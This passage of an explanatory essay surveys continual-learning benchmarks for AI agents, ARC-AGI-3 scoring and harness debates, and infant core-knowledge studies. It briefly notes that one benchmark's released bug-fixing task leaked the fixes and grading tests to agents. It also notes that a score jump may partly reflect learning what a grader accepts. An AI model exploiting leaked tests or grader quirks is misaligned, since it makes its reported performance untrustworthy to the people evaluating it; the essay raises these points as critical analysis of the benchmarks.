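No system could reach a normalized gain of 100% here, because that would require answering every question correctly without any queries, and an agent can't count the verified purchases in a database without querying it. An agent that needed exactly one query per question would have a normalized gain of about 92%.

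A weak model that improves a lot can have a high gain and still do poor work, so the benchmark also reports a normalized reward. It uses the same formula but always starts from the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its memory wiped. Claude Code's normalized reward on the database task is 48%.

### Where experience helped

The best system overall was also one of the simplest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its whole history kept in the context, had a normalized reward of 22.3% and a normalized gain of 25.4%, averaged over the six tasks. The average hides large differences, which the totals for each task reveal:

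| Task | Problems | What an agent can learn | Average reward, memory wiped | Average reward, with history | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | 0.43 | 0.83 | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 | Names, units and layout | 0.16 | 0.38 | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 0.22 | 0.41 | 24% |
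| Bug fixing | 19 | Layout and tests of two codebases | 0.37 | 0.51 | 23% |
| Patient survival | 20 | How patients' traits affect survival | 0.029 | 0.038 | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three opponents | 2.64 | 2.83 | 3% |

(The maximum reward is 1 in the first four tasks, 0.162 for patient survival and 9.49 for poker.)

Nearly half of the 25.4% comes from the furniture forecasts, and without them the average would be about 16%. In that task the agent also keeps its files from one year's forecast to the next, so it can save programs and fitted models as well as remember the conversation.

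The radio task best isolates the effect of memory. One scan shows only the transmitters that happen to be on, so all twelve systems scored the same 0.22 when the researchers wiped their memories. With history, their scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.51.

### Comparing memory designs

Asawa and colleagues compared the plain history with other forms of memory. With a notepad, the model repeatedly rewrites its own notes, which the harness puts into the next prompt. Mem0 extracts facts from each step and later retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem. Claude Code and Codex keep a single conversation and compact it when it grows too long.

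| Model | Memory | Normalized reward | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27 |
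| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. ACE was clearly worse than GPT-5.4's plain history, gaining less than half as much at more than three times the cost, but Mem0 matched the plain history's gain at the same cost. The margins of error are also wide, about nine points either way for GPT-5.4's plain history.

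No design was best at everything. On the furniture forecasts Sonnet did best with the notepad, perhaps because a few growth rates fit easily into notes. At poker it won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands with no memory, but only 115 with the notepad. The agent faces three opponents with different habits in turn, so notes about one may mislead it about the next.

### Holding on to wrong beliefs

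Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when the feedback contradicted it. After the database migration, for example, an agent that relies on its old facts keeps answering incorrectly, even though it is told each time that it was wrong. When someone at the Snorkel AI talk asked why plain history beat agents that edit their own memory, Asawa guessed that a belief is harder to revise once the agent has processed it and written it down, but said the question was open.

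Some agents instead overreacted to the latest result. In the furniture task, an agent decided from its last score that it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it predicted about 230 a year for five years, with no growth. The next score was slightly worse, so the agent decided it had forecast too few. It then predicted 321 in the first year, rising by about 16% a year to 580, and never tried a forecast in between.

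In the survival task, an agent estimates survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of studies, none of which measures every trait. At the fifteenth study, one agent found that 28 of the groups depended on traits missing from that study's data. It decided that these groups came "from a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same figures, even though it had seen earlier studies that measured those traits. Agents get no score between studies in this task, so the agent had no way to find out that its estimates were poor.

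In this last case the agent had stored the evidence but didn't use it, so a longer context or a bigger notes file would not have helped. Updating the weights might have helped if it had taught the agent to look for connections between studies, but the experiment did not test that.

### Newer models and mixed work

The official leaderboard, on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, still listed the same twelve systems in late November 2026, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. Some of its figures are very different from the paper's. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad has a reward of 13.2% on the leaderboard and 3.5% in the paper, and Opus 4.7 with its whole history has 18.3% on the leaderboard and 10.2% in the paper. The leader is the same, with a reward of 19.6% and a gain of 24.1%.

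Researchers at Meta have run newer models on a changed version of the test. Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, shuffled the six tasks together with 97 banking customer-service problems, which is closer to how work reaches an office. They compared four arrangements:

- The agent starts every problem with no memory.
- All problems share one history.
- A language model sorts each new problem into a group, without being told which task it belongs to, and each group has its own history.
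- The sorting model also picks a kind of memory for each group, such as the whole history, a list of lessons, or a statistical model fitted to past numbers.

Averaged over four models, the normalized gain was 1.5% with one shared history, 22% with sorted histories, and 28% with sorted histories and a choice of memory. In the last setup, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 38%, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash about 27% each, and the older Claude Opus 4.7 21%. Opus 5 did slightly worse with one shared history than with no memory.

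Each history could hold only 100,000 tokens, after which the harness dropped the oldest text. A single shared history therefore had to fit seven kinds of work into the same space that each sorted history had to itself, so some of the benefit of sorting may come from the extra room. Even so, the result suggests that an agent that helps an architects' office with invoices, site visits and client emails shouldn't keep all of that work in one history.

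Philip and colleagues also found faults in the original test. In the released version of the bug-fixing task, the agent's copy of each codebase included the project's later history, with the fixes, and the tests used for grading. They removed both, and they deleted the agent's files between furniture forecasts because the agent could use them to remember things outside the memory under test. Because of these changes, their scores cannot be compared with the leaderboard's. Nobody has shown that any agent used the leaked fixes or tests, but the published bug-fixing scores deserve less trust than the others.

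### Twelve hours on one task

Another way to measure learning is to give an agent one hard task and a long time to work on it. *EdgeBench* (2026), which ByteDance's research group Seed published in July, has 134 such tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents can work on each for at least 12 hours. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, and as many as 320.

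The agent can get feedback by running its own tests any number of times and by submitting its work to a separate grader, which checks it against hidden criteria and returns a score or comments. The harness also grades the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result, so the researchers can plot performance over time. They ran each of five models three times on every task, for a total of about 38,000 hours including some longer runs.

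Progress on a single task was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. The average over all 134 tasks followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

S(t) is the agent's best score within the first t hours, S_max is the ceiling it approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling, and β sets how steep the rise is. A hypothetical agent with a ceiling of 60 points, a halfway time of two hours and β equal to 1 would have 30 points after two hours, 45 after six and about 51 after twelve. An agent with the same ceiling that learned twice as fast would reach 45 after three hours.

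The curve fitted each model's average almost perfectly, and a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the twelve hours to within a point. Other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well (an average error of 0.40 points compared with 0.39), so the evidence for an S-shape is much stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

EdgeBench found that the speed of learning has roughly doubled every three months among leading models released since September 2025. If that continued for nine months, agents would learn about eight times as fast.

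However, the score reflects ability as well as learning. An agent that quickly writes good code climbs the curve faster even if it learns nothing from its mistakes. ByteDance's researchers report that a longer context improves retention and that one continuous run beats several independent restarts, so experience within the run does help. Because the curve records the best score so far, an agent that broke its own earlier work would lose nothing. An agent that spends 12 hours learning how a codebase works has no later task on which to use that knowledge, whereas the database task tests almost only that kind of reuse.

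### What an agent can take from an earlier task

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew on existing benchmarks for *ContinualSkillBench*, which Asawa warns against, but tried to pick tasks that share skills. They chose 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics) and arranged them from easy to hard. After each task, the agent sees feedback and can write or revise "skills", instructions it saves for later use.

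Across three models, doing the tasks in sequence beat doing them separately in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. The average improvement was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 17%. Scores improved most in healthcare and least in mathematics, which fits Asawa's point about exams. On average, only about a third of the skills a task required had come up earlier in the sequence, which limited what an agent could reuse.

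In a smaller comparison with two models and three fields, the average score was 0.469 when the agent did each task separately, 0.585 when it kept its history and feedback, and 0.582 when it also kept skills. Saved skills did not raise the average score, but they helped when an answer had to match exactly. History and feedback alone worked better for open-ended work. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex and used them less often.

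Some of the improvement may come from learning what the grader accepts. On healthcare questions with one exact answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's accuracy rose from 32% to 86%, and the feedback may have taught it the expected form of an answer as well as some medicine.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes another benchmark, AgentCL, which uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning to test memory and whether agents can combine what they learned from separate tasks. Because researchers control the sequence, they can check whether an earlier task that should help with a later one actually does.

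The content of the experience also matters a lot. *AhaBench* (2026) tested models on problems related to ones they had already seen. GPT-5.4 got 56.5% right without help, 73.9% after seeing only the answers to related problems, and 95.7% after seeing worked procedures. *Learning on the Job* (2026) compared an agent's own experience with instruction, using Mistral Large with its weights frozen. The agent passed 6.4% of its tasks with no memory, 10.3% after learning from experience, and 17.0% after instruction. Similarly, in the office, the agent learns only one unsuitable time if Ms Lindqvist turns down nine o'clock, but it learns a general rule if she writes that she doesn't do mornings.

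*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the benchmark that most resembles a career. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments, and an agent has to pass one to get the next. Weights stay frozen, but agents can keep notes and skills throughout. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Giving agents feedback on a failed attempt and one chance to revise raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. These scores don't measure how much experience contributed, because a very able model could pass all five assignments without learning anything from the first four.

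### Sessions that never reset

Experience can also make an agent worse. *No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026) took two established benchmarks, GAIA2 for general assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for programming, and ran their tasks one after another in a single session, so the conversation, the files and the agent's earlier mistakes all carried over. Agents that scored well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable. Voss (2026) summarises the study in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* but gives no figure for the drop.

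This seems to conflict with Continual Learning Bench, where keeping everything usually helped. The most likely explanation is that the tasks in GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro are independent by design, so most of the accumulated history is clutter. The same thing happened when Meta's researchers mixed seven kinds of work in one history.

Froger and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of tasks, so that a model's earlier actions affected its later tasks. These models were more reliable in long sessions, and the improvement carried over to types of tasks they had not trained on.

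Choosing what to retrieve matters in long sessions for the same reason. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on twelve rounds of code repair, keeping the saved skills the same and changing only which kinds of task could retrieve them. That change alone determined whether a skill that helped on its own kind of task raised or lowered the agent's overall score. *SCLATE* (2026) compared three harnesses with their built-in memory and with three added memory systems, across ten models. No combination was best for every model, and the added systems did not reliably beat the built-in ones.

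### Text or weights

These results can be read as evidence that learning through text is a poor substitute for learning in the weights, or that it is improving quickly enough to replace it.

Asawa expects another year or two of easy improvements to text memory, after which he thinks only systems that change their weights will learn properly. He would train them from scratch, much as Javed would. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for changing weights. Its system updates a model's weights while the model is in use, and replays stored experience. On one adversarial task, it transferred more to new situations and forgot less than a model that learned in its context. Cost is another argument for changing weights. In the Meta experiment, running Opus 5 through all 398 problems cost about $162 with no memory and $914 with one shared history, because the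 model had to keep rereading it. Sorting the histories into groups cut that to $425, and also choosing a kind of memory for each group cut it to $317.

The benchmarks are weaker evidence for the first reading than they seem. Continual Learning Bench did not test any system that updates its weights, so a gain of 25% doesn't show that such a system would gain more. The remaining 75% also includes reward that no learner could collect, such as the reward for answering database questions without a query. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for comparison. In the experiment with twenty invented facts, a line in the prompt worked much better than training the fact into the weights.

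The second reading has better support on the sequences tested so far, which range from about a dozen problems to a few hundred. Sorting the histories raised the gain from almost nothing to 22%, and choosing a kind of memory for each group raised it to 28%, with the same models and weights. The newer models in that experiment also gained more than Opus 4.7 did, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

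The trend in EdgeBench supports both readings. The agents learned within a run with their weights frozen, but each new generation learned faster largely because its developers had trained new weights. Froger's result is similar, since the model handled its history better after training changed its weights once. The most successful approach so far has been to train a model to use a history well and keep the particular facts in text. An office agent built this way would need retraining every few months, which companies that sell models already do.

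Neither reading has been tested on a long sequence of tasks. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench is 120 hands of poker, and Asawa notes that people keep learning over hundreds or thousands of tasks. He asks whether plain history would perform worse over that many tasks and whether weight updates would then look better. The architects' agent would reach that many tasks within a few years.

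## The ARC-AGI-3 games and learning an unfamiliar world

Little in the architects' office is new to a language model, because its training text includes many clients, calendars and awkward replies. Putting an agent in a world that no text describes helps to show whether it can learn from experience. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released 135 small worlds of this kind as a test called ARC-AGI-3. The test follows Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. An agent plays games it has never seen, without instructions, and the Foundation compares the number of actions it needs with the number people need.

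### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the keys do or how to win. According to the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the official prompt for models contains little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

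In the game tu93, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. In s5i5, clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured mechanisms. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has worked out so far, so the player must carry lessons from one level to the next. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes this as continual learning, although it lasts only as long as the game.

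The designers tried to make sure outside knowledge would not help. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things or conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. The designers also rejected any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

The Foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The public games are easier, and the hidden ones mostly work differently. A score on the public games is weaker evidence of learning, because the agent's developers may have studied them.

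### Scoring

The Foundation tested each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco, who were also playing it for the first time. The baseline for a level, h, is the middle action count among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Thinking, or running code outside the game, doesn't count as an action. In the average for a game, level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. To limit costs, the Foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline on a level. Take an invented game with six levels:

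| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 40 | 6% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 20 | 115% (225% before the cap) |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 6 | 6 | 50 | Stopped at 250 | 0% |

The weighted scores add up to 9.41 out of 21, or 45%. A further rule limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 15/21 or 71%, so an agent cannot make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. (The formula printed in the paper also squares the 1.15, but its text caps a level at 115%.)

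The March rules were stricter, with the second-best player's action count as the baseline and a 100% cap on each level's score. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the Foundation changed both. In at least one level, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess made the lowest action count impossible, so the baseline depended partly on luck. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one, where they fell short, would still finish below 100%. The agent in the table would have scored 42% under that cap. The Foundation says the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

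Some critics thought the scoring made AI look worse than it was. LessWrong user momom2 called the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis to get the result one wants. momom2 also argued that the measure hides superhuman play and is close to a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches people.

The complaint about the human side is fair. When the Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers finished each one. On the public games, 145 of the 342 recorded attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten testers finished the game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. The baseline for each level also leaves out anyone who failed it. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% represents a good player.

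The complaint about the AI side is weaker, because the agents were failing even though squaring made their early scores look smaller. The Foundation stops agents at five times the baseline, so any level an agent completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. If an agent's total score is 0.5%, the levels it completed can therefore carry at most an eighth of the total weight. The first two levels of a six-level game alone carry a seventh, so in most games the agent cannot have got far beyond the easy opening levels.

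### From March to July

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also stayed below 1%.

These models played through a very plain harness, which passed them the grid and carried their replies forward. The Foundation had also paid outside researchers to build better harnesses using three of the public games. A team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search through its past actions. This raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but on bp35 the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that a harness built for particular games doesn't help on others, and it kept such harnesses off its official leaderboard. It wants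 to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who wrote the harness. To make the point, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The Duke result supports that conclusion less clearly than it seems to. The Decoder described tr87 as a known game, but the Foundation says the researchers worked on three other games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. Unless the researchers had seen that version of tr87 some other way, the harness succeeded on one new game and failed on another.

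In July, OpenAI researchers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults they found in the official harness. After every action, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is only enough for about forty grids of 4,096 cells each.

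OpenAI's researchers kept the model's reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Neither change gave the model any information about the games. The office agent would have the same problem if its harness deleted its reasons for offering Ms Lindqvist two o'clock as soon as the agent sent the email.

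*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, goes further with Schema, a harness that prescribes a method. The model decides which parts of the picture are objects, writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and plans its moves by running it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games. When it scored below 80 on a game, it got another run with more reasoning, and the better result counted. The model had thus scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games with the same weights.

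### Astra's symbolic notes

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, performed much better on the hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Foundation's standard harness is the same for every company, and the model has to decide what to keep in its visible notes. The provider adapter uses the memory features the company designed for its model, which for OpenAI are the retained reasoning and compaction its researchers had recommended in July. Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

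With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The Foundation had expected people to keep their lead in action efficiency even after AI could finish the games. momom2's point about superhuman play applies here, since the scoring caps would hide an advantage of this size, which shows only in the raw action counts. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 per game they tried, before bonuses.

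Astra's notes explain part of its success. In them it developed its own shorthand for each game. In s5i5, where the player adjusts coloured mechanisms, Astra referred to colours by number and wrote this plan:

extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1

It means the player should lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 one back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 one to 1. Another line listed where to click for each operation, for example "rotate=(49,18)". In a game called wa30, the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the direction the player faced. A few such lines can replace dozens of grids of 4,096 cells. According to the Foundation, other models write similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and held more information.

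The PRO-LONG harness also let Astra run code, and Astra used it to build tools for each game. For tu93, it wrote a program to navigate the maze, added rules for combat, modelled the patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Human testers had no such tools, so these results measure the model and its tools together.

The notes are a world model in LeCun's sense, because Astra used them to work out what its actions would do. But Astra wrote them in symbols while it played, whereas LeCun wants a network to learn abstract descriptions during training. The notes also differ from the network in the orbit experiments, which predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly without finding Newton's law. Useful notes on s5i5 have to state what each control does, which is a rule of the game rather than a summary of past pictures.

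One way to test whether a model has captured a game's real rules is to change the game. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes an agent that uses Claude Opus 5 to write compact algebraic models of the public games. After the researchers rearranged the layout of one game, the agent's model still predicted the next layout correctly in all 4,160 cases. They also changed the rules of another game, and the agent's model of that game flagged all 4,031 resulting moves as inconsistent with what it had learned. The first model therefore captured more than the scenes the agent had seen, and the second was specific enough to be wrong when the rules changed. The agent finished all 183 levels of the public games in 7,448 actions, 43% of the human baseline.

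### Scores in November

By November several companies had models that scored close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores for many models but doesn't label the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores with both harnesses for some of these models, and the high scores in *Results* match those from the adapter runs.

| Model | Company's own adapter | Standard harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
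| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% (probably with the adapter) | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Most of the smaller or open-weight models the Foundation tested did far worse. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. Coloured grids alone don't explain the low scores, since Inkling 2 Small gets 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, which has puzzles to solve instead of games to explore.

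### Learning with files and no weight training on the games

An open-weight model can do much better than these scores suggest. The ARC Prize competition requires programs that run offline on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights, which runs inside Codex, the same kind of harness as the office agent's. Frieder compressed the model to fit on a single graphics card, where it had nine hours to play. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. (That leaderboard is separate from the final private ranking, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.)

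Frieder trained no weights on the test games. An agent learns a game in these steps:

1. It forms a hypothesis about the rules and tests it with a short batch of actions.
2. It saves the result in its files, which contain confirmed rules, hypotheses it has ruled out and scripts it can use again.
3. When the context fills up, a new one starts and the agent continues from the files.

The list of rejected hypotheses is a sensible precaution, since agents in Continual Learning Bench held stubbornly to their early beliefs. An agent that has written down why an idea failed is less likely to return to it.

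The instruction to test matters too. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) studied a compressed version of the same Qwen model on the public games and found that it "States the Rules but Skips the Test", in the words of the subtitle. The model could complete a level while two explanations of the rules were still possible, then fail the next level because it had relied on the wrong one. But making it check more uses computing time, fills the context with added descriptions, and lowers the score through exploratory actions.

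After six hours, one of the two final submissions to the competition's tracks switched to weights that Frieder had trained by reinforcement learning on recordings of the system's own runs. These weights were ready before play began and nothing in the test games changed them, so this isn't what Sutton means by learning in the weights. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices together.

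Training a model's weights on play can also make it worse at new games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a fine-tuning experiment that took over 80% of the researchers' training budget. The model's error on the training data fell from 11% to 6%, but it got significantly worse at unfamiliar games. It had memorised paths to particular coordinates. The experiment shows that a network can learn the moves of old games without learning how to work out a new one, but it does not show that all weight training fails.

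These results refute the claim that an agent with frozen weights cannot learn anything really new from experience. The rules of a hidden game are not in the training text, and an agent must work out the earlier levels to win a late one efficiently. The best agents finish the levels in fewer actions than most people who finish them. The narrower claim that the model itself learns nothing still holds, since the lessons stay in the context and files.

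### How much credit belongs to the harness

The Foundation and OpenAI disagree about how to test models fairly. The Foundation holds that a future general intelligence should manage with a minimal interface, and that giving every model the same interface makes the comparison fair. OpenAI's researchers reply that a test always measures the model together with the settings around it, and that a generic harness deprives a model of the memory it was trained to use. Since September the Foundation has reported both kinds of score.

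The figures support part of each position. With the harness fixed, newer models account for most of the progress, because the best score with the Foundation's plain interface rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2%. Changing only the harness can still raise a model's score substantially, as it did by 48 points for Gemini 4 Argon. But a good harness did not make up for a weak model in spring, when Opus 4.6 still scored 0% on bp35 with the Duke software.

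The meaning of a score also depends on what the harness adds. Retained reasoning and compaction contain nothing about games and would help an agent process invoices just as well. Schema adds a method of inquiry that people designed. A program that replays human moves adds the answers. Each of these leaves the model with less credit than the one before, but only the last makes the score meaningless.

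The boundary between model and harness also moves over time, as the Foundation expected. It points out that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, began as a technique that researchers applied from outside the model, and that companies later trained models to do it unprompted. Something similar may have happened with symbolic rules. In July, Zeng and colleagues needed a special harness to make a model write down each game's rules, and by September Astra was writing them in its own notation.

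Weaker models depend more on details of the harness. In the same study as the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers tried to save space by replacing the code in the agent's history with short comments describing it. In 97.7% of turns, the model then copied the comments instead of writing code, and it cleared none of 97 levels. So a small model's score of 3% may reflect its harness as well as its ability to learn.

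A test of whether an agentic system can learn should count the harness, because the system consists of the model and the software around it. Tests with the standard harness instead measure how well the model can manage its own memory when the software does almost nothing for it.

### What earlier training may have supplied

The Foundation doesn't think hiding the games fully protects against prior practice. It believes that leading models had trained on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its earlier tests, whether or not their developers were targeting the tests. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoned about "Magenta (6)" and "Green (3)", the colours that the Foundation's puzzles assign to those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither the puzzles nor the colours. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar tasks, solve them, check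 the solutions and train on the successful reasoning.

Someone could do the same with small turn-based games. The Foundation's defence is that the hidden games differ from the public ones, so practising on imitations of the public games should help less. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports its results on the public games separately because people have discussed them so widely that models may know them. This is a reason to give Astra's 99.9% on hidden games more weight than Schema's 95% on public ones.

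Even a model that had never seen a similar game would have read about mazes, keys, guards and switches, and it could write search programs. Without such knowledge, it would probably not have guessed that a shape following the player is an enemy. But the human testers also had decades of experience, and some had surely played video games.

Chollet's 2019 definition takes such head starts into account, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game, so it would ignore months of earlier training on similar games. The designers tried to solve this problem by building games that require only core knowledge, which limits how much specific preparation can help but can't make two learners' histories equal. The problem does not arise under Legg and Hutter's definition, which considers only how well an agent achieves its goals.

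If Astra did learn from practice games how to explore, form hypotheses and write rules, then its weights would hold a general method of learning, and it would use that method to learn each new game in context. Froger's experiment with long sessions, in which training on sequences of tasks made agents better at later ones, suggests the same division between weights and context.

### Closed games and open worlds

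The Foundation does not call Astra's result proof of general intelligence. It notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If pressing a key moves a block to the left, the agent can write this down once and rely on it. The foreman from the earlier example answers 35% of calls, and an agent that rings once learns very little about that rate. It also has to decide whether a missed call means the foreman is busy, has changed phones or has left the job. Symbolic notes like Astra's suit deterministic games much better than dealings with people, because a short rule can describe exactly what a key does but can describe a person only roughly.

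A closed-ended game has a definite goal that its designers have made sure the player can reach. The agent isn't told what winning looks like, but it can safely assume that there is a way to win and that everything it needs is somewhere in the grid. Jaeger argues that an algorithm cannot work out what is relevant in an undefined problem. The games are evidence that a program can find a hidden goal and the facts relevant to it when someone has arranged for that goal to exist, but not that it can do so otherwise. On a building site, an agent may have to decide whether a late delivery is a problem at all, and the answer may depend on a conversation that nobody wrote down.

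The feedback is also unusually good, as it was for AlphaProof. An agent knows immediately when it has completed a level, and some games let it undo a move.

Finally, the test scores each game separately, so it gives no credit for improving from one game to the next. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tries to measure this improvement. Its ARC-AGI-3 track gives an agent a stream of eight new levels from each of 15 of the public games. It then tests the agent on four more levels from each of those games and four levels from each of ten games that were not in the stream. An agent that had become better at learning games, rather than merely memorising the 15, would also improve on the other ten.

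## Studies of newborn animals and infants

The designers of the ARC-AGI-3 games assumed that every player has core knowledge. Adults have it, but they have also spent decades among objects. A baby who expects a hidden ball to still be there may have been born with the concept of a lasting object, or only with a way of learning that finds lasting objects quickly. The body may also contribute, since the eyes and head movements determine what reaches the brain. Or the baby may simply have learned this from seeing many balls. Psychologists have designed experiments to tell these explanations apart, and some now train neural networks alongside the animals they raise.

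### Core knowledge

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, the Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2024), a prominent defender of inborn knowledge, argues that infants start with at least six systems of core knowledge, which deal with places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. The object system treats a grape and a car alike, as solid things that move along continuous paths. Spelke places these systems between perception and belief because they work automatically and unconsciously from birth, as perception does, but concern properties that nobody can see, such as the solidity of an object one hasn't touched. Many animals seem to share these systems, so Spelke thinks they evolved long ago.

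Babies can't report what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look at events. Infants lose interest in an event they have seen repeatedly and look longer at something new. *Initial knowledge* (Spelke, 1994) describes an experiment published by the psychologist William Ball in 1973. Ball showed infants an object that moved behind a screen. A second object, half hidden at the far side of the screen, then began to move in the same direction. Adults infer that the first object hit the second.

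Ball repeated this until the infants looked at it less, and then showed them two versions with nothing hidden. In one version the objects touched, and in the other the first object stopped short and the second moved anyway. The infants looked longer at the version without contact, as expected if they had inferred a collision and so found that version more novel. Infants might simply like watching a gap, so Ball also showed both versions to infants who had never seen the hidden event and compared the two groups' preferences. Another team later got the same result.

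Spelke concludes from such experiments that three principles guide infants' reasoning about objects: objects move as connected wholes, they follow unbroken and unobstructed paths, and they affect each other's motion only by touching.

Spelke's case that infants don't learn these principles depends partly on what infants fail to expect. In one comparison, an object moved behind a screen, which researchers then removed to show the object at rest. Young infants looked longer if it was somewhere it could not have reached by any unobstructed path, but not if it could have got there only by changing direction for no reason. They also seemed not to expect unsupported objects to fall. Yet falling and smooth motion are easy to observe, whereas it is hard to observe that objects continue to exist, because they leave a baby's view with every eye movement. Spelke argues that infants learning from experience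 would have learned the obvious regularities first.

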